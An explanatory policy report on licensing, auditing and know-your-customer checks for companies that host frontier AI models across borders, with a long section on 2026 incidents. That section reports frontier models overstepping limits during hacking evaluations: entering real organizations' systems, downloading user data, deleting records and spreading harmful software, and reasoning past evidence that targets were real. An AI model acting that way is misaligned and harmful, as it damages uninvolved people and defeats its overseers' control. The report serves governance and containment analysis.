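# Licensing and oversight of companies that host frontier AI models for clients in other countries

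## Who hosts frontier models, and which states can reach the host

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough specialized chips can run it. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it often happens on machines that neither the developer nor the user owns. For example, a bank may send questions to a cloud company, which runs a model that a third company trained. The cloud company is then a third-party host, meaning that it runs a model, or supplies the computing power for it, but is neither the model's developer nor its end user.

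A host may operate in one state (the host state) while its client is based in another (the client state) and the model's developer in a third (the developer state). Governments have written their rules for frontier AI mostly for developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) compares the computing-power thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice. All three base duties on the computing power used to train a model, and none on the computing power used to run it (inference). A company that trains nothing can therefore host a frontier model without crossing any of these thresholds.

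Whether the host state should step in, with a license or with auditors, depends partly on what a host is in a position to know. That varies a good deal from one kind of host to another. (The vocabulary does not help. Cloud companies call the developer the "model provider", researchers call the cloud company a "compute provider", and EU law has a definition of "provider" of its own, which the section on the European Union takes up.)

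### Five hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see requests and outputs | Who can cut off a user | What the operator cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud platform offers a developer's closed model under contract | The platform, or the developer on the platform's machines | The platform, the developer or both, depending on their terms | Whoever runs the service; the developer also through its terms | The people behind a client's account; how the developer trained the model |
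| A company serves an open-weight model without any contract with its developer | The company, like anyone else who has downloaded them | The company | The company | The people behind a client's account; copies that run elsewhere |
| A provider rents out computing power | The customer, on rented machines | The customer | The customer; the provider can close the customer's whole account | Code, data and which model is running |
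| A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling | The tenant, on its own machines | The tenant | The tenant; the operator can only shut out the tenant as a whole | Anything inside the machines |
| A testing firm runs a client's model | Often still the developer | The testing firm and, usually, the developer | Either can stop a test | The weights, if it reaches the model over a network |

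Hosting arrangements vary most for closed models on cloud platforms. For example, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, offers Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, and divides the work differently with each. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), these three providers control two thirds of the global cloud market.

AWS runs developers' models itself, in a service named Bedrock. According to its *Data protection* documentation, AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in each region, copies the developer's software into that account and gives the developer no access to it. The developer therefore cannot see the logs or the clients' prompts. By default AWS staff do not look at them either, but AWS makes exceptions for some of the most capable models. As of November 2026, the terms in *Data retention* normally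 required a client who wanted Fable 5 to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. Anthropic requires the review as a condition of access but receives none of the content. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may ask a client to explain its use of the service, and may suspend a client who breaks the terms or does not reply.

Google also runs the model, but it lets the developer monitor how clients use it. For models it labels "Advanced AI", including Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Google and the developer both use automated tools to check the logs for abuse. Clients who want Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Google can suspend a client. The developer must approve any exemption from logging.

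Anthropic operates the Claude models that clients buy through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options. Anthropic runs some Claude models on Microsoft's machines, and it runs all of them, including Fable 5, on its own infrastructure. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the company that operates the inference and processes the data. Under both options, the client logs in through Microsoft and pays Microsoft. Microsoft therefore sells access to Fable 5 but does not host it. Microsoft does run OpenAI's models itself, and it assures clients that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. A law that licensed "cloud platforms that offer AI models" would cover companies that only sell access to a model, companies that supply the machines for another company to run it on, and companies that run it themselves.

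These divisions of labor also change quickly. When Fable 5 first appeared on Bedrock in June 2026, clients could use it only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, according to the security analysis firm Securosis. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote in a support article that the data would stay in AWS's environment. By November, AWS had taken over the review and described the sharing option as a legacy setting. Within about five months, new terms of service alone had changed who could read clients' requests. This account relies on the companies' own descriptions of what they do, which is one reason to want an outside auditor.

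Open-weight models are simpler because the developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can host the model and the developer need not be involved. When another company hosts the model, the developer doesn't see clients' requests and cannot cut anyone off. AWS, for example, offers DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese developer, and tells clients that the model works independently of DeepSeek's own data collection. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a government agency can run gpt-oss, two open-weight models from OpenAI, on a network with no outside connection and has no usage policy to negotiate with OpenAI.

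In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and its staff wanted AI help with the evidence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that commercially hosted frontier models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, themselves, which also kept the evidence away from outside model providers. Hugging Face was both host and user, so there was no third-party host to oversee. But a company that ran the same model for paying clients could decide just as freely which safeguards to keep.

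A provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rents out raw computing power over a network, knows much less about what happens on its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and interviews to identify what information these companies hold. They know the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, as well as how many chips of each type the customer rents and for how long, how much power the machines draw and how much traffic passes between them. They have deliberately built their services so that they do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

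Heim and colleagues think this is enough to tell a large training run from inference at scale. Such a training run keeps tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with little traffic to the outside internet. In one experiment, a classifier sorted AI workloads by type of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers in this field had mostly produced the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer could also disguise the pattern, though this would probably slow the work.

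The provider cannot tell from such signals which model is running. It can close an account, and routinely does, but it cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. AWS, which faces the same limit, lets organizations block DeepSeek models in their own accounts but warns that the block does not cover models running directly on rented machines.

Heim and colleagues want hosts to secure model weights, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. They were writing about companies that rent out computing power. Their definition excludes services that offer a ready-made model, though they thought the same four roles could help there too. Their argument is therefore mainly about companies that cannot tell which model is running on their own machines.

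A colocation operator cannot log in to the tenant's computers. Of the signals listed above, it has only the tenant's name, the power draw and whatever it learns from guarding the building. It can sanction the tenant only by cutting the power or denying access to the building, which cuts off all of the tenant's clients at once. Operators in Malaysia have this limited view (see the section on Malaysia and Singapore).

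Testing firms are an unusual case because their client is the developer. A developer might hire one to find out whether its model can break into computer systems. The firm builds the test environment, including its targets and network rules, and the model can act in it over a network while the weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of this kind in which Claude models reached the internet from within, or while working with, an outside partner's environment. Anthropic still had records of the tests, and Fortune (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs afterwards. Members of the public send no requests in these tests. The testing firm is responsible for controlling the model's access to other people's computers, and a rule about screening customers would not help with that.

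A host partly chooses how much it sees. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* points out that control triggers liability under several bodies of law, and that cloud companies have taken on control or given it up accordingly. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* explains that Microsoft can either host a model and process the prompts itself or place the weights on virtual machines that the customer manages. The weights can run in Microsoft's data centers either way, but Microsoft is much less able to watch them when the customer manages the machines. If a host state put duties only on hosts that process prompts, it would give them a reason to push clients toward customer-managed machines.

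### What each state can base a claim on

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main legal bases for a state's authority over companies that run data centers. The usual basis is territory. A state may regulate conduct within its borders, so the host state has the most obvious claim. The same principle extends to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, and a client state would rely on this if a foreign host harmed people on its soil. Another basis is nationality, which allows a state to regulate its own companies wherever they act. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored.

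The origin of the technology is a third, less settled basis for jurisdiction over a host. A state whose companies design the chips or the model can require its permission for export and attach conditions that still apply abroad, as the United States does with advanced chips. These controls give a state some power over foreign hosts with which it has no other tie.

The operator's nationality matters more than a map of data centers would suggest, because a large data center outside the United States is often run by a company that also answers to the US government. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment, and for 56% of investment in projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by investment. The figures are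 rough because investment stands in for computing power, data collection ended in 2024, and the researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of total investment.

Securosis warned that prompts shared with Anthropic would come within reach of the CLOUD Act, the US law on data held by US companies. AWS is also a US company, so prompts it held were already within reach. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Claude through Microsoft's platform, which offered a US data zone but no European one.

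A state may also claim authority over a host without being able to control it. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments can claim the same data center, and that the outcome depends on who can enforce an order, whether the company cooperates and what agreements the states already have. It can even be hard to establish whose territory a request was processed in. Ansari observes that cloud companies' records show the region to which they routed a request but don't prove which machine answered it. If an AWS client lets requests move between regions, AWS stores any retained prompts in the region that processed them, so the client can end up with several host states and hardly notice.

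### License, registration, audit, certification and customer checks

People who call for "oversight" of hosts may have any of five things in mind.

A license is permission that an authority must give before an activity is lawful, and that it can withdraw. In US banking, for example, a firm without a charter may not take federally insured deposits, and Heim and colleagues mention this as a model for security rules on hosts. Registration is much less demanding, because the company only tells the authority that it exists, who runs it and perhaps what it does, and needs no approval. Under the EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, data center operators must register with their national cybersecurity agency, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. Registration gives the state a list of the hosts on its territory, without which it can hardly license or audit them.

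An audit is an outside party's check of a company's conduct against a stated standard. None of the laws Ansari compared sets such a standard for inference. An audit also needs evidence that the host cannot fake, because an auditor who reads only the host's own logs would learn only what the host chose to log. Ansari rated twenty technical tools for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference and found that fifteen have a working commercial basis today, but that finding applies to cooperative hosts. A dishonest host might misstate which model it runs, and Ansari rated none of the twenty tools adequate against a highly capable host backed by a state.

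A certificate confirms that a company met a standard when it was audited. Anthropic, for example, holds certificates for ISO 27001, which covers information security, and ISO 42001, which covers AI management. Buyers ask for such certificates, and a state could require one for a license, but they provide little information about who a host's customers are.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige the host to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it does with the service. The state supervises the host, and the host checks its clients, much as banks do. Ansari distinguishes these checks from the account checks that large platforms already make, which establish that a request came from a certain account. Account checks need not reveal who is behind the account, which is what the host needs to know when the customer is a shell company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing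 from the stricter checks that banks run on risky customers, which trace the person who ultimately owns or controls a company.

The five measures are easy to combine. For example, a license can require a yearly audit and a know-your-customer (KYC) procedure, and lapse if the host fails to meet either requirement. Of the five, only a license lets the state prevent a host from starting up.

### Ostler, an invented company

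The later sections apply these ideas to an imaginary host called Ostler. Its registered office and engineers are in state A. It owns several thousand AI chips, which it keeps in a hall rented from a colocation operator in A. It uses them to run a frontier model under a contract with the model's developer, which is in state B. All of Ostler's clients are in state C, and nobody in A uses the service. The chips also come from B. If they came from a fourth state, that state would have some power over Ostler too.

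State A has the best legal claim, since everything that Ostler does happens there. It can ask who owns the company and who directs it. If A belongs to the EU, it can also ask Ostler's landlord a fair amount. The landlord has to register, manage cyber risks and report incidents, and as the article on Mondaq stresses, it cannot pass these obligations down to its tenants. The trouble is that the landlord does not know what its tenant's machines are doing. Ostler does know, and it may owe some cybersecurity duties of its own as a cloud service. But the questions that matter for a frontier model are different ones:

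- Which model are you running, and is it the version that the developer supplied?
- Who are your clients, and who owns them?
- Do you keep records of requests, and does anybody review them?
- Can you shut off a client tonight if you have to?

A may ask Ostler all of these questions, but Ostler has no duty to answer under the training thresholds that Ansari compared, because it has not trained a model. A court order in a criminal case could force it to answer some of them, but only after something has gone wrong. A also has little reason to ask, because it has no clients of its own to protect.

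State B has no jurisdiction over Ostler based on territory or nationality, but it does have jurisdiction over the developer. B can ask the developer whom it allows to host the model, on what terms, and whether it can see what Ostler's clients request. The three cloud platforms show that a developer may be able to see clients' requests on one platform but not on another, even when the model is the same. B can also attach conditions when it permits the export of the chips. B may know more about Ostler than A does if the developer negotiated for the information and B has the power to demand it.

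State C is home to the people who stand to gain or lose, but it has the least power over the host. It can question its own companies about where their data goes and who can read it. Where the client is a bank, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance may even apply to the data center's operator, according to the same article on Mondaq. C can claim authority over Ostler because of effects within its territory, and write to the company on that basis. If Ostler ignores the letter, C can forbid its own companies to buy the service. It cannot enter the data hall in A or seize logs there without A's help.

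If Ostler switches to an open-weight model, it no longer has a contract with the developer. The developer doesn't know that Ostler is using the model, so B has nobody to ask about it, and only the conditions on the chips still apply. C's position doesn't change. A is then the only state that can send someone to inspect the machines, but it still has no rule on what the inspector should check.

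## Testing firms that ran other companies' models: the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, frontier models from four US developers broke into the systems of real organizations while Irregular, a testing firm, was measuring the models' hacking ability. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated computer to retrieve hidden information. The developer switches off safeguards that come with the released model because they would hide what it can do. In these tests, the simulated network was connected to the internet by mistake.

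Anthropic reported three intrusions on July 30 and named Irregular as the partner in all of them. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which dated from January and happened in a test built by the same partner. OpenAI (2026) reported a case at Irregular on August 4, Meta followed on August 5, and Google confirmed three intrusions in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular has confirmed that the cases at all four companies belong to the same issue. (OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI ran that test itself and treats it as a separate incident.)

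| Developer | Real systems entered | How the developer found out | Notice to victims | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | Three organizations | Its own review, July 23–24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Third parties, not named | Its own review, August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI | One website | From Irregular, July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |
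| Meta | One company | From Irregular, late July | No date published | August 5 |
| Google | Three companies | From Irregular, late July | No date published | September 18 |

### What the models did

Anthropic has published the most detail. In one test, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that also belonged to a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In July Anthropic reported that the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online that ran on 15 real systems, and the model then entered a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization and stopped after concluding that its target was real. The January case involved an early version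 of Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's model entered a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI that it had found no effects beyond that site's own data. Huo (2026) called Meta's announcement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta made the announcement after Mann published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited a source who said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

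Google's model entered the systems of three companies. Heather Adkins, a vice president for security at Google, said it stopped in all three cases, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's reporting.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in the test and added hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the intrusions would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A rule on containment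 could therefore have prevented them despite the models' faults.

### The machines and the mistake

The simulated targets had addresses inside Irregular's own network, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Anthropic writes that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its sensitive systems, but does not say who owned that infrastructure. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report in which thirty authors write that outside testers almost never receive a closed model's weights. If Irregular did not receive the weights, the models ran on the developers' machines.

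The companies do not fully agree on who left the connection open. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI refers to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and adds that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. Irregular accepts that access was open unintentionally and attributes the choice of name to human oversight. It now plans to document each test's setup with its clients. These accounts suggest that neither side had clear responsibility for checking that the environment was sealed. A license condition could assign that responsibility.

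The companies also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to the single test scenario with the unlucky name. Anthropic writes that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one of them matches Irregular's description. Two of Google's three cases also differ from that description, since the model reached companies whose login details it had found online. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest took place in January. If Anthropic is right, the fault lay in how Irregular set up its environments, or in how the two companies agreed on the setup, and withdrawing one scenario would not have fixed it. So far the public has only the companies' accounts. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four Claude incidents, with access to transcripts and employees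 for an initial eight weeks.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time because they were rare and hard to tell apart from normal testing. Irregular runs thousands of simulations per model, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. They usually came late, after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitoring does little to help, because a model that is attacking its simulated target as instructed also sets off the alarms. An inspector could have found the problem without finding the runs where they occurred, by testing before the exercise began whether the machines could reach the internet.

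### The gap in incident reporting

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, where it found its first three cases. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The search missed the January case, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

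A duty to report incidents would have made a difference from the end of July, though it could not have stopped the intrusions, which nobody knew about at the time. Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27, Irregular told OpenAI two days later, and Google heard by the end of the month. Irregular was then in the best position to know how many of its clients the fault had affected. On August 7 it declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The public learned six weeks later that Google had been affected too.

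Irregular says it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security experts complain that the account leaves key questions open, and the article notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. The article mentions only three affected developers, so Irregular probably published before Google's confirmation. If so, one affected client had known for weeks but had not yet commented when Irregular published.

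Google made sure the three companies heard about the intrusions, but it saw no need to tell the public because the model had done the companies no damage. A reporting rule that applied only to harmful incidents might also have let Google keep quiet, even though its three cases were evidence of a fault that caused harm elsewhere.

None of the published accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular mentions a report to a public authority. Anthropic lists Irregular, the affected organizations and the operators of a software registry among those it notified. The companies may have informed authorities privately, but US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) had to ask Meta whether it had told any federal agency and when it had told the victim.

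Other testing firms can choose how much to disclose. METR (2026) volunteered in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. That is encouraging, though Anthropic's first scan missed a case.

To be useful, a reporting duty would have to cover the testing firm as well as its clients. If each developer reports only its own incident, an authority receives four separate reports and has to work out that they have a common cause. The testing firm can tell the authority this on the first day. Keeping these reports confidential would address at least some of the worry that a firm would expose its clients by reporting.

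### Conditions that the developers now set

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review turned up transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the end of August it had resumed the external ones, on conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

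- Run the test in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Check that the exercise has a solution, since models that cannot complete a task often look for a way around it.
- State in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

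This works like a private license. Anthropic gives a firm permission to test its models, attaches conditions and can presumably withdraw the permission. But the conditions cover only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic describes no outside check on whether testers comply. Anthropic also needs the test results before it can release a model, so it has a reason to be lenient when a deadline is close. A public authority would not have that conflict, although it would probably know less about the tests.

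OpenAI announced its own review. It wanted to agree with its testers on how to isolate and monitor tests, when to stop them and whom to notify. It also planned to discuss shared practices with national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers. Without shared practices, a testing firm with four large clients may have to follow four different sets of rules.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the test is built. Semafor reports that the firm has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. But Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and testing without it may underestimate the danger.

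The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does run such tests. It deliberately gave models internet access in an evaluation that began on July 25. OpenAI reports that AISI found 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on August 3.

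Public ownership did not prevent the problem, but monitoring shortened it from months to days. This is a single case, and AISI had the advantage of knowing that the connection was open, but it still suggests that a licensing authority should ask for live monitoring as well as isolation. A flat ban on internet access would rule out some of the more realistic tests and would not help if a firm wrongly believed it was complying.

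### Which state could have stepped in

Irregular was founded in 2023, is based in Tel Aviv and has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Semafor reports that it has offices in Israel and the United States. The choice of host state depends on where the company is incorporated and where the machines are. Office addresses do not establish where it is incorporated, and neither Irregular's account nor OpenAI's gives the machines' location.

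If Irregular ran the tests from Tel Aviv, Israel had the most direct claim to regulate the firm. It could have required a license before the firm opened for business, an inspection of each type of test environment, and a report as soon as the firm learned that a model had entered a real system. This work would mostly have benefited people abroad, as state A's would in the Ostler example. A slow licensing procedure might also be hard on a firm with 45 employees whose clients expect results within three days.

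The United States is both the client state and the developer state here, since all four clients are American developers. It could regulate Irregular's US office directly. It could also forbid developers to give unreleased models to a tester that has not passed an inspection, which would work wherever the tester's machines are. For this market, a condition on developers looks more effective than a license from the host state, at least while the leading developers are in one country. But developers could respond by moving the tests in-house. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an in-house test, and such tests also lack some of the independence that makes outside testers useful.

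The victims may have been in yet another state. They were not clients of Irregular or the developers, so they had no contract through which to demand precautions. Their state could base a claim on the effects within its territory, but it would first have to learn of the intrusion. None of the developers has publicly named the affected organizations, and at least two of those organizations did not know about the intrusions.

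### Official inquiries and the nearest legal duties

US legislators have mostly questioned the developers. Blunt Rochester asked Meta to describe Irregular's test environment, explain the misconfiguration and provide a timeline by September 7. She also called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Cumhuriyet's Turkish report *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* says three House Democrats demanded that five developers submit reports on unauthorized intrusions by October 2, including a full inventory of attempts to access outside systems.

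In September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to take up AI legislation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their complaint about "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. The article also mentions an investigation led by Senator Josh Hawley, but it concerns the attack on Hugging Face. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and passage of her AI oversight bill, the FRONTIER Act, after Anthropic's July disclosure. The public interest coalition in that article objected that companies can run consequential tests of frontier systems without legally enforceable standards for containment and independent oversight.

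These people want standards, disclosure and oversight, but none of them is reported to have proposed a license for testing firms. Irregular has responded to the criticism by promising a white paper on best practices and calling for clearer ways for organizations to share information. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told The Indian Express that the models had made the firm's error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade Research, said in the same article that the world needs firms like Irregular, but that testers and government regulators both need better safeguards.

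Congress may yet question Irregular itself. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says that Democrats take control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on January 3, 2027. A subpoena could in principle reach Irregular's US office, but it would be harder to enforce against staff or records in Tel Aviv.

Two US state measures come closest to a standing duty. One is California's AB 1405, which concerns a registry of AI auditors. It would apply to Irregular only if California counts a capability test as an audit. There is good reason to distinguish the two, because an audit checks whether a company has met a standard, and Irregular was measuring what a model could do when told to attack something. Even a registered firm would not have to seal its test environment or report an intrusion unless California attached those duties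 to registration.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Testing someone else's model does not make a firm a developer, so the audits would reach Irregular at most through its clients. For example, an auditor could ask Anthropic how it verifies its testers' environments, if the audit standard includes outside testing. That check would be useful, but it would happen only once a year, and the auditor would examine each developer separately, although the fault in 2026 lay with a supplier that the developers shared.

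## Customer checks by cloud providers: the know-your-customer proposals

An inspection of Irregular's test environments would have shown how the firm ran its tests. With most other hosts, governments also want to know who the customers are. Know-your-customer (KYC) proposals would require hosts to identify their customers and report the risky ones.

The know-your-customer idea came out of a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over a network, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed customer checks instead of a ban on such rentals. A government cannot take back a chip once it is abroad, but a cloud company can end a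 rental at any time and knows how much computing power the customer has used. Egan and Heim also feared that under a ban American companies would lose business while Chinese customers found other suppliers.

### How the 2023 scheme works

The checks apply only to customers who use a lot of computing power, which Egan and Heim measure as the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. They suggest setting the initial threshold at the level needed to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, but give no figure. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ operations.

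Egan and Heim set the threshold high because the most capable models, and with them the most worrying new abilities, tend to come from the largest training runs. Few customers train models on that scale, and those who do can afford some paperwork (GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train). Checks on everyone who trains a model would also produce more information than officials could use. The scheme leaves out smaller specialized models, including some that raise concerns about biochemical weapons. Egan and Heim would leave those to other safeguards. They also want the government to review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer operations.

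The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider establishes who it is. It asks for proof of incorporation and the names of directors, and identifies everyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It checks the answers against government registries.
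3. The customer states in general terms what it wants the computing power for and whether it will sublet any. The provider then watches for use that does not fit.
4. The provider keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused.
5. It reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than current leading models need.
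6. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the check, the provider cuts it off. The government can also order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer.

Step 3 is the weakest step. Companies already have ownership documents ready for their banks, but a provider can hardly verify a customer's stated purpose. Training and large-scale inference both need many chips, so the number of chips alone doesn't show which one a customer is doing. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

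Egan and Heim also want the Department of Commerce to forbid providers to sell above-threshold computing power to companies on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign organizations, unless the department has licensed the sale. Their scheme does not require the hosts themselves to be licensed.

Banking history suggests that know-your-customer duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers learned to split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines and suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

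### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim, Egan and colleagues later made customer checks part of four broader roles for companies that rent out computing power.

| Role | What the provider does | What it needs | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects model weights, training data and trade secrets | Guards, updated firmware, firewalls, separation between customers | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, inadequate against state-backed ones |
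| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their use of the machines | Billing and monitoring records, stored securely | High; providers already do it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much computing power it takes | Identity documents, chip-hours, data on power and network traffic | Likely for very large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Slows or cuts off customers who break the rules | Control over accounts and machines | High for a whole account, not yet possible for a single model |

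Verification is the most demanding role. Providers can probably tell training from inference without reading customer data, as the first section explained. They can also estimate how much computation a customer has used. The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. The result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips between several jobs. A provider can refine the estimate with data from counters on the chips, memory traffic or power use.

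Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare what they are running. The provider would compare the declaration with these signals and ask questions when the two do not match. The provider still could not check which data went into a model or whether the model passed a safety test. Modern chips contain sealed areas, called trusted execution environments, that might let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

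All four roles depend on the provider being honest. The risk of false reports is greatest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, because both gain from fast progress. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, a whistleblower scheme and possibly a license for the provider, like those for operators of critical infrastructure. The provider license comes close to the host-state license discussed in this report, but they mention it only briefly.

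### The US proposal of January 2024

The US Department of Commerce proposed part of this in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before anyone could identify them. The second, Executive Order 14110, extended the policy to the training of AI models.

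Every US company that sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have had to run a customer identification program. It would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign owners. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and certify its compliance once a year, stating how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

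These checks had no computing threshold, so even a free trial account would have been covered. But the Department of Commerce asked for less information than Egan and Heim recommended. It left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

The AI duty was much narrower. A provider would have had to report when it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was using its service to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The provider would have had to name the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. The department planned to define such models by technical conditions that it could update as the technology changed.

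The proposals would also have allowed US providers to work only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent program, and required them to drop any reseller that failed to do so within 30 days. After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted or prohibited accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a whole country.

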